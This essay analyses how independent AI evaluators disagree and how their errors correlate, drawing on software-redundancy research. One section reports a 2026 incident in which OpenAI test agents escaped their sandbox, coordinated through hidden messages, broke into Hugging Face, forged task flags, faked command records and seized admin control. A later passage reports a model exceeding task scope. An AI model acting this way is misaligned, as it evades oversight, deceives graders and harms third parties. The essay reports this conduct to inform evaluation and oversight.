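Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Most of these numbers don't conflict. UK AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, while CAISI's eight-month figure also covers mathematics, science and abstract puzzles. The two institutes' hacking results roughly agree. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's hacking challenges and level with Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, on UK AISI's short tasks.

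Epoch AI's four months is an average over several models, so it is quite possible for a particular model to lag by eight. Any conversion from scores on Epoch's index to months is also rough. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months can still be shorter, because closed models improved in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed about five months earlier, in November 2025. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is nearly 11 points wide, wider than the average gap between open and closed models.

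DeepSeek and CAISI do disagree about how capable DeepSeek V4 Pro is overall. DeepSeek estimated that it was two months behind the leading models, and CAISI estimated eight. CAISI's own table partly supports DeepSeek, because V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6 on most of the public science and mathematics tests. But many of those scores are above 90%, and a test on which nearly every strong model does well can't show which is stronger. V4 Pro did worse on other tests, scoring 44% on PortBench against 60% for Opus 4.6, and 32% on the hacking challenges against 46%.

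One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's training data contained material from public benchmarks, which would raise its scores on them. The model did worse on PortBench, which is private, and on ARC-AGI-2, which is nearly private. But it also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public, so leaked tests are probably only part of the explanation. The model may also be weaker at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles. On the general question, CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to report.

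### Three inquiries into one break-in

In July 2026 several teams separately investigated the same incident. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had meant to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but they got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI determined that its own agents were responsible.

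Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated. METR and Redwood Research carried out a third inquiry together, with two METR staff and one person from Redwood. They differed in what they could see:

| Inquiry | Evidence | Period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records from its own systems | The intrusion | No view of what happened inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Training runs, infrastructure records, security alerts, agents' reasoning | May to July | It was investigating itself |
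| METR and Redwood | Over 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | Mostly 7–13 July | No direct access to OpenAI's systems |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the whole attack. But according to noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, the company's later technical timeline described a single agent from a single run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by contrast, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the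 group could learn something. Hugging Face could hardly have known this, because the agents coordinated mostly on OpenAI's side.

The inquiries also disagree about motive. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the breach saying that the only customer content the intruders reached was five datasets, apparently connected to cyber challenges and their solutions. OpenAI likewise wrote that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR and Redwood think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag (the string that proves success) for any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

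Both accounts may be partly right. In OpenAI's timeline, agents asked for material about the test exercises on 8 July, three days before the start of the large attack that METR and Redwood describe. The agents could have started by looking for answers and then turned to the scorer. Their motive matters for prevention. If they wanted answers, evaluators should keep answer keys out of reach. If they wanted to fool the scorer, that would not have helped much, and it would be better to remove the tasks that can't be solved honestly, since those drove many of the agents to cheat.

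METR's estimate of how many such tasks there are also differs from OpenAI's. METR cites the benchmark's authors' estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Models may have solved some of the tasks that can't be exploited as intended in other ways, or the authors' estimate may be too high.

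The accounts also conflict on whether the records are reliable. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the record of a command, so the transcript didn't show what the agent had done. All of these looked like small trials. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. OpenAI may have been referring to a different set of logs, but an outsider can't tell. Someone who read only OpenAI's account would not know about the possible discrepancy.

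OpenAI found things that METR and Redwood had agreed to leave out of scope. Agents had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May, during training. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory and shut it down, and two days later OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. OpenAI also found that some of its training had rewarded models for probing their surroundings in unintended ways. These findings are more useful for preventing a repeat than anything an inquiry limited to one week in July could have found.

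OpenAI's report also omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR and Redwood don't print the full prompt either, but they report that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. So the agents had not simply misunderstood the task.

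The quality of the outside inquiry depended heavily on what OpenAI provided. On their first visit, METR and Redwood had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they couldn't tell from the sample how many agents had stayed out of the attack. On their third visit, they received nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had accessed the message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anything, and revised their report substantially. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the material, and could check only part of its work by hand. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI used their findings in it, so the two reports are not fully independent.

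### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

Closed models are harder to compare, because outside evaluators usually depend on the developer for access before release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out in September 2026, had several outside testers:

- UK AISI tested whether the model stays within the limits of a task. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, in a minority of cases Astra went beyond a scope that the instructions had spelled out. Some of these cases were simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install.
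- Apollo Research tested whether it falsifies data, and found that it did so much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.
- SecureBio tested it on biology during its four-day window.
- External testers took part in attempts to get past its safeguards, which OpenAI combined with its own attacks.

The evaluators studied some of the same subjects but mostly ran different tests. UK AISI and Apollo both looked for behaviour OpenAI wouldn't want, but UK AISI tested for overstepping a task's limits and Apollo for inventing data. The low rate of falsification Apollo found therefore can't confirm or refute UK AISI's finding about supply-chain attacks. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's result on data fits that claim, while UK AISI's finding is a reason for caution about it. No second published biology test shows whether SecureBio missed anything in its four days, though government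 evaluators may have tested the same things without publishing the results.

A developer that invites three evaluators with different specialties learns about more subjects than one that has three teams test the same subject, but it learns less about how reliable each result is. I suspect most developers and evaluators would accept that tradeoff when access lasts only a few days. So three outside names in a system card don't necessarily mean that three teams checked the same finding.

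OpenAI said its outside testers had confirmed that the launch version of GPT-5.5, released in April, blocked every verified serious jailbreak for cyber misuse. UK AISI worked on the same safeguards but, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), could not properly test the final version. That left OpenAI's own account as the only evidence that the final safeguards worked.

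### What the spread is worth to a decision-maker

Careful analysts can reach different results from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records from professional football and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Each team chose its own statistical method and decided which other factors to adjust for. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (a ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of the spread.

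If the researchers had hired only one of those teams, they might well have got a confident answer that most of the other teams would have rejected. AI evaluators have more room to diverge than the football analysts did because they also choose their own tasks, tools and computing limits, so they are unlikely to all report the same lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two or three results are usually too few for readers to see where most of the answers lie, which they could see from the 29 football results.

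With so few results, a decision-maker gains most from knowing why they differ. For example, an official who has to tell hospitals how soon a freely available model might match today's best closed models at hacking needs the cyber figures, because UK AISI presents the lag as preparation time for defenders. CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro measures general ability, so it doesn't apply here. GLM-5.2 was the stronger open-weight model at hacking, and two institutes using different tests put it about four months behind. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models, so I'd plan for four months or a little less. The seven-month lag in simulated attacks is a reason to hope that open models will take longer to match closed ones at long, unaided attacks. All of this assumes that past lags are a good guide, and UK AISI says its figures can't predict whether open models will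 repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

The drawback of separate evaluations is that someone has to compare them. An official without technical staff may not notice that "8 months" and "5 months" refer to different abilities, and may average them or pick whichever supports a policy already under consideration. A company that wants to look competitive can quote the two-month figure. Separate reports also take longer to read. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is 37 pages and METR and Redwood's is 91, and a regulator who wants to know the agents' motive has to compare both.

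Evaluators could remove some of this burden without merging their tests. They could report each lag with the ability it refers to, the reference model and the date the evaluator fixed its list of tests. They could also run a few shared tasks alongside their own, so that readers could tell differences in set-up from differences in what the model can do.

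## How the errors of several evaluators combine

CAISI and UK AISI both placed GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models at hacking. The second result adds a lot if the two institutes err independently, but very little if the same things mislead both. Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same problem in the 1980s. They had several teams write the same program, hoping that the versions wouldn't share faults, and worked out both the theory and a way to test it.

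The probabilities for AI evaluators below are round numbers that illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of how often any real evaluator is wrong.

### Two evaluators and one dangerous model

Suppose each of two evaluators has probability $p$ of missing a model's dangerous ability. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability $p^2$. With $p = 0.2$, a single evaluator misses one dangerous model in 5, and both evaluators miss one in 25.

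Independence here means that learning that the first evaluator missed the danger tells you nothing about whether the second did. To allow for dependence, let $M_1$ equal 1 if the first evaluator misses and 0 if not, and define $M_2$ the same way for the second. Each has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The covariance of the two is the probability that both miss minus $p^2$, and the correlation $\rho$ is that covariance divided by $p(1-p)$. Rearranging gives

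$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If each of two evaluators misses a dangerous model with probability $p = 0.2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability 0.04 at $\rho = 0$, 0.12 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.20 at $\rho = 1$. At $\rho = 1$ the second evaluator adds no protection, because it misses exactly when the first one does. At $\rho = 0.5$ it still helps, but the pair lets through three times as many dangerous models as an independent pair would.

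Dividing by $p$ gives $p + \rho(1-p)$, the chance that the second evaluator misses when the first has missed. With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 0.6. So an official who hears "we found nothing" from the second evaluator should be much less reassured than its usual error rate of 0.2 would suggest.

### Why teams that never talk can fail together

Sharing software or training can lead evaluators to make the same mistakes, but errors can also be correlated between teams that share nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the majority output is used.

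They illustrate the point with coins. Suppose that two similar coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual figure is 26%. The coins don't influence each other, but if one lands tails, the condition is more likely to be the one that favours tails, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

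The general version replaces the condition with an input $x$ and defines $\theta(x)$ as the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of $x$. Two teams picked at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

where $p$ is the average of $\theta$. Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that $\rho = \mathrm{Var}(\theta)/(p(1-p))$. A variance can't be negative, so on average the teams fail together more often than independent teams would, unless every input is equally hard.

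For evaluators, the "input" is a dangerous model and $\theta$ is the share of competent evaluators who would miss the danger. Suppose 5% of evaluators miss each of the easier half of dangers, and 35% miss each of the harder half. The average is still 0.2, but two evaluators both miss with probability 0.0625 instead of 0.04, and $\rho$ is about 0.14. Now suppose every evaluator misses the same one danger in nine, perhaps because the ability only appears with a kind of tool that none of them has thought to build, and each has a 10% chance of missing any other danger. The average is again 0.2, but $\rho$ is 0.5. So a government cannot make two teams' errors independent just by forbidding them to talk.

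What it can do is make the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams with different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance between evaluators' errors can be negative. Suppose half of dangers are biological and half are cyber, evaluator A misses 35% of the biological ones and 5% of the cyber ones, and evaluator B has the opposite strengths. Each misses 20% overall, but both miss the same danger only 1.75% of the time, less than half the 4% rate for independent evaluators.

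This looks like a strong argument for separate evaluators with different specialties, but it only works if both cover the whole range of dangers at least moderately well. If A never tests biology, its miss rate there is 100% and the pair is only as good as B. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn that nobody could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. They do accept the more modest conclusion that two different methods of equal quality should do better than the same method used twice by separate teams.

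It matters that the methods are of equal quality because, as they point out, if method B is much less reliable than A, two teams using A can do better than one using A and one using B, even though the A and B teams tend to fail in different places. When any one success is enough and the methods are otherwise equal, spreading the teams evenly is best. With five teams and three methods, for example, two teams on A, two on B and one on C are better than three on A and one on each of the others.

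### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write programs that read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They gave all the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Twenty-seven programs entered the experiment, after each had passed its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

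The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the inputs eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected independence. Their test statistic was about 100, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject it with 99% confidence.

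About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. The programmers made these mistakes independently, because of gaps in understanding that many capable people share, and programs from both universities had them.

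The published counts from this experiment give an average correlation $\rho$ of only about 0.02 between two programs. Two programs still failed together about 26 times as often as the square of the average failure rate $p$, because $p$ was only 0.0007 and $\rho\,p(1-p)$ is much larger than $p^2$ when $p$ is that small. For evaluators who miss 20% of dangers, a correlation of 0.02 would raise the chance of a double miss only from 0.040 to 0.043. So the software result doesn't show that evaluators' errors are strongly correlated, but even a weak correlation matters more as evaluators get better.

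Redundancy still reduced failures on average. Knight and Leveson later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs that vote, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. But some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. As Knight and Leveson quote them, they made two main arguments. The first was that the experiment had no bearing on N-version programming done properly, because it tested a "casual programming process" with students, a small problem and too little testing. The second was that UCLA's own study, which used six programs in six languages and stricter rules, found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance.

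Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. UCLA had published no failure rates that would show whether this happened. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's six programs were less diverse than their own 27, because UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported a NASA-led follow-up with 20 programs from four universities, and it also found that failures were not independent. Its co-authors included both Knight and John Kelly, one of the former students who had criticised him.

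Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the narrow question of independence. The critics' broader claim, that a more disciplined process would reduce shared failures, was still untested when Knight and Leveson replied. Knight and Leveson also wrote that their own result may or may not extend to other programs.

Extending it to AI evaluators is a bigger step, because Knight and Leveson had a million inputs and a trusted answer for each, while an evaluator gives one judgement on a model, and the truth may come out much later or never. Suppose two evaluators have each assessed ten dangerous models, and each misses the danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, there is a 66% chance that they never missed the same model. If the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.5, the chance is still 28%. So the absence of a shared miss over ten dangerous models is only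 weak evidence of independence. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They found that experiments can't establish that separately written versions of such software fail independently.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback that the formulas leave out. Airbus used different software versions in the A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing's reason was that it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important way to catch errors in the requirements. Similarly, an evaluator who is not allowed to talk to others could keep testing for the wrong danger when a single conversation would have revealed the mistake.

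### What a fifth evaluator adds

Evaluators often produce a number instead of a yes or no, such as how many months a model lags behind the leading one. Suppose $n$ evaluators each make an estimate whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If the evaluators were independent, the average of $m$ estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of evaluators:

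$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Five evaluators at $\rho = 0.5$ count as 1.67 independent ones, and ten count as 1.82. The count stays below 2 however many evaluators are added, because it approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows. At $\rho = 0.2$ the limit is 5.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for information sources in general, with particular attention to errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution. They found that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as some smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

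The formula assumes that all evaluators are equally accurate, all pairs are equally correlated, and the combined estimate is a simple average. An evaluator that is much more accurate than the others, or that uses a quite different method, should get more weight. At $\rho = 0.5$, a sixth evaluator that works the same way as the first five would barely reduce the error of the average. The money would probably be better spent on a different method.

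The effective number is also only a rough guide to yes-or-no findings, because the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. With $p = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, five evaluators all miss with probability 0.111 in the example where one danger in nine is a blind spot for everyone, and adding more evaluators barely reduces this. If the difficulty of dangers instead varies smoothly (following a beta distribution with the same average and correlation), the probability is 0.059 and keeps falling as more evaluators join. With full independence it would be 0.0003. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

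### Who can stop a release

A government that uses several evaluators has to turn their findings into one decision. Suppose three evaluators test a model, and each misses a real danger with probability 0.2 and raises a false alarm about a safe model with probability 0.1. The government could stop the release if any evaluator raises an alarm, if at least two do, or only if all three do.

The table gives the error rates for each rule when the evaluators' errors are independent and when they have a correlation of 0.5. The correlated columns assume that a common cause sometimes makes all three evaluators wrong at once, as in the blind-spot example, and that false alarms are correlated in the same way. All the numbers are illustrative.

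| Rule for stopping release | Miss, independent | False alarm, independent | Miss, ρ = 0.5 | False alarm, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one alarm | 0.008 | 0.271 | 0.112 | 0.188 |
| Two of three | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.136 | 0.060 |
| All three | 0.488 | 0.001 | 0.352 | 0.053 |

With independent evaluators, the any-alarm rule catches dangerous models very well, but it would hold back more than a quarter of safe ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Compared with two-of-three, the any-alarm rule lowers the miss rate by 0.096 and raises the false-alarm rate by 0.243. If one model in ten is dangerous, it is the better rule only when a miss is at least about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems plausible for an ability that could help cause a pandemic, but much less so for a slight improvement in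 finding common software bugs.

Correlation removes most of the any-alarm rule's advantage. At $\rho = 0.5$, the any-alarm rule misses 11.2% of dangers and the two-of-three rule misses 13.6%, but the any-alarm rule still raises about three times as many false alarms. For it to be the better choice, a miss must now be about 48 times as bad as a false alarm. The case for giving every evaluator a veto therefore depends heavily on how differently the evaluators work.

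The French mathematician Condorcet published the jury theorem in 1785. It shows that if voters are each right more than half the time and err independently, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. For example, if evaluators err independently and each has a miss rate of 0.2, a majority of three misses 0.104 of dangers and a majority of five misses 0.058. The rate keeps falling towards zero as more evaluators are added.

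Eckhardt and Lee's model can serve as a version of the theorem for dependent votes. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases that more than half of all possible teams get wrong (plus half of any cases on which teams split evenly). In the blind-spot example, a majority of three has a miss rate of 0.136, a majority of five has a rate of 0.119, and no majority, however large, has a rate below 0.111.

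They worked through several invented cases for software:

- With a low average failure rate and moderate variation in difficulty, it took 17 versions to reach a failure probability below one in a billion. The independence assumption predicts that five would do.
- When some inputs defeated more than half of all teams, the best number of versions was seven, and adding more made the system slightly worse.
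- When all the failures came from inputs that defeated 60% of teams, a single version was better than any majority.

If 60% of evaluators would miss a danger, one evaluator misses it 60% of the time and a majority of three misses it 65% of the time. A majority vote is therefore a poor rule for new kinds of danger, which most evaluators may not yet know how to find.

Using different methods can also make a majority vote less accurate, as Littlewood and colleagues note. Suppose there are three rare kinds of danger, X, Y and Z, and each makes up 10% of all dangers. Evaluator A always misses X and Y, B always misses Y and Z, C always misses X and Z, and all three catch everything else. Each evaluator misses 20% of dangers. But two of the three miss every X, every Y and every Z, so the majority misses 30%, while three copies of any one of them would miss only 20%. Under the any-alarm rule, the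 three different evaluators miss nothing, because at least one of them catches each danger. A government that hires diverse evaluators can therefore lose the benefit of their diversity by taking a majority vote.

### One large team or two small ones

The discussion so far has assumed that each extra evaluator costs nothing. In practice, two teams often have to split a budget that one team could have had to itself, so each does shallower work.

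Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a model's danger falls in a team's blind spot, where no amount of effort would find it. If the danger falls outside the blind spot, a team with the whole budget still has a 0.05 chance of missing it. A pooled team with the whole budget then misses the danger with probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.145$.

If two teams each get half the budget, and effort works like repeated independent searches, each team has a $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.224$ chance of missing a danger it could find. Each team's overall chance of missing a danger is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.224 = 0.301$, about twice that of the pooled team. But the danger goes undetected only if both teams miss it. The probability of that is $0.301^2 = 0.091$ if their blind spots are independent. If their blind spots are the same, it is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.224^2 = 0.145$, the same as for the pooled team.

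Separate teams therefore do better here only because they have different blind spots. More money doesn't remove the pooled team's blind spot. Doubling its budget lowers its miss rate from 0.145 to 0.102, which is still higher than the rate for the two small teams, at twice their total cost. Most of the gain from separation comes from adding the second team. Three teams with a third of the budget each would have a miss rate of 0.080.

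The two small teams lose their advantage if the split wastes too much effort, for example because each has to do work that a pooled team would do only once. If their blind spots are independent, two teams do better only if each has at least about 39% of the pooled team's effort. Together that is about 78%, so the split can waste up to about 22% of the effort before pooling becomes the better choice.

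This comparison is generous to small teams, partly because it assumes that effort divides neatly. Some dangers may only appear after weeks of elicitation, and a team that can afford only the automated tests may have almost no chance of finding them. Two separate teams miss less than the pooled team as long as each half-budget team misses no more than about 31% of the dangers it could find. If each misses 50%, the two teams miss 0.30 between them, twice as much as the pooled team.

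The comparison also assumes that either team's alarm stops the release. If each team raises a false alarm for 10% of safe models, two independent teams raise at least one for 19% of them. A government that acts only when both teams agree would miss about half of all dangers with the two small teams, and would do much better with one pooled team.

### One evaluator for each developer

"Several evaluators" can mean several bodies testing the same model or each developer having its own evaluator, and the two arrangements have very different effects. Suppose five developers each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and each uses its own independent evaluator, which has a 0.2 chance of missing it. The chance that at least one evaluator misses it is $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. If one body with the same 0.2 chance of a miss assessed all five models with the same method, and either caught the ability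 in all of them or missed it in all of them, the chance of any miss would be 0.2.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that also arises when each developer has a separate evaluator. When several people each have the power to do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, it happens more often than it should, even if they all want what is best for everyone, because it only takes one person who is too optimistic. Here, the most mistaken of the five evaluators determines whether the dangerous ability reaches the public. The paper proposes a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from going ahead alone.

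The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the paper itself concedes that the historical record doesn't support its principle. That is a reason to be careful about applying the principle everywhere, but a weaker one for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. Giving every evaluator a veto creates the opposite problem, because a single overly pessimistic evaluator can block a release. This is why the any-alarm rule had a false alarm rate of 0.271.

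How much worse 0.67 is than 0.2 depends on how harm grows with the number of dangerous models released. Under both arrangements, an average of one dangerous model out of five is released. Separate evaluators usually let through one or two, while the shared assessment usually lets through none and sometimes lets through all five. If one release does nearly as much damage as five, the shared assessment is much better. If harm grows in proportion to the number of dangerous models in use, the two arrangements are about equal on average, though a government may find it harder to cope with five at once.

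Correlated errors help when each developer has its own evaluator, because the misses tend to occur together. In the blind-spot example, the chance that at least one of the five evaluators misses falls from 0.67 to 0.48 when $\rho = 0.5$.

Having several evaluators test every model works better than either arrangement. If three independent evaluators test all five models and any alarm stops the release of that model, each dangerous model gets through with probability 0.008, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 0.04. This takes fifteen evaluations instead of five, and it brings back the false alarms that the any-alarm rule causes. The improvement also depends heavily on the evaluators' errors being independent. If all fifteen evaluations share the blind spots of the earlier example, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through rises from 0.04 to about 0.12.

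Evaluators who each work for one developer could get much of the same benefit more cheaply by sharing their findings. If an evaluator who spots the danger in one model warns the other four, and that warning is enough for them to find it too, the danger reaches the public only when all five miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.0003.

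## Why separate evaluators can make the same mistake

Evaluators who never speak to each other may still use the same software, test questions, kind of grader or contractor, and they always test the same model. Each of these raises the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and so the chance that they all miss a danger. An evaluator can remove some of these causes by changing how it works, but others would remain even if a government hired ten evaluators instead of two.

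### Shared software

Many evaluators run their tests on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source harness. CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and used UK AISI's published version of FrontierScience, a set of hard science questions. UK AISI says that Inspect's users include other government institutions and that more than 240 people have contributed to it.

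Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but it switched to Inspect in November 2024 after a three-month trial. *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that staff had found it painful to convert their tests for partners who used other software, and that they expected UK AISI to build features that would have taken Apollo months. It also lists drawbacks, such as less control over the design and weeks of migration with new bugs to find, but not the risk of sharing a fault with every other user. That omission is understandable, because Apollo benefits from the saved work, while the loss of a separate framework mostly hurts people who want to compare several evaluators' results.

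Faults do turn up in Inspect, and a fault in a shared tool reaches everyone who uses the affected feature. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists these among the problems that its developers fixed in October 2026:

- Two automatic scorers gave full marks whenever the clean-up of the text left the correct answer blank.
- Blank options in multiple-choice questions shifted the letters of the other options.
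- For OpenAI's reasoning models, Inspect counted some earlier reasoning twice, so it condensed the record of the model's work too early.

The first of these could make a model look stronger than it is. The last could lower scores on long tasks, but only for OpenAI models, which would distort comparisons between developers. The release that fixed the double counting also changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and Inspect's developers warned that baseline scores might shift on a rerun. None of these entries links a fault to a published result, so it is unclear whether a bug in Inspect has ever changed an evaluator's verdict.

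Sharing software also helps, since more users find more bugs. Suppose a private harness has a 10% chance of a fault that spoils a given test, and Inspect has only a 3% chance. If private harnesses fail independently, two evaluators using their own would both get a spoiled result 1% of the time, compared with 3% if both used Inspect. Switching to Inspect makes each evaluator more reliable, but it also makes them more likely to both get a spoiled result on the same test.

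CAISI checks its set-up mainly by reproducing some of the developer's published scores, but this would not catch every fault of this kind. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, which consist of questions and answers, so a fault in the agent loop would not affect them. Running a sample of agent tasks in a second harness would be a better check. CAISI came close to this on ExploitBench, where it tuned Inspect's agent to match the benchmark's official public version.

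Evaluators can also read the transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a case study in which the institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faulty tools, both of which can make a capable model look weak. Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, gives each test a version number that changes when old and new scores stop being comparable, according to its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*. If evaluators publish that number and the version of Inspect they used, readers can work out which results a later fix affects.

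### Shared tests with errors in them

An evaluator who adopts a public test also adopts its mistakes. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how much effort it takes to judge the quality of a published test, and how poor documentation makes the original results hard to reproduce.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems that CAISI and many others use, is the clearest case. OpenAI developed it, and in February 2026 published an audit that concluded it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. Any two evaluators who use the benchmark will mark some of the same correct answers wrong.

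The leaked problems push scores up. A model that failed all 82 of the faulty problems could score at most about 85%, yet CAISI's July 2026 results put Claude Opus 4.8 at 87.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 89.6%. The models may have remembered the fixes, but it's also possible that the faulty tests accept some correct solutions or that CAISI gives partial credit. Nobody can tell from the score how much of it comes from skill.

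CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in both its May and July 2026 assessments, months after the audit. It also had a private software test, PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. Because CAISI weighted its subjects equally, SWE-bench Verified counted for at most a tenth of DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score. CAISI also had a reason to keep an old test, since its scale needs tests that both old and new models have taken. Still, an evaluator who relied on SWE-bench Verified alone would have thought the gap was much smaller, and so would a second evaluator who reran it.

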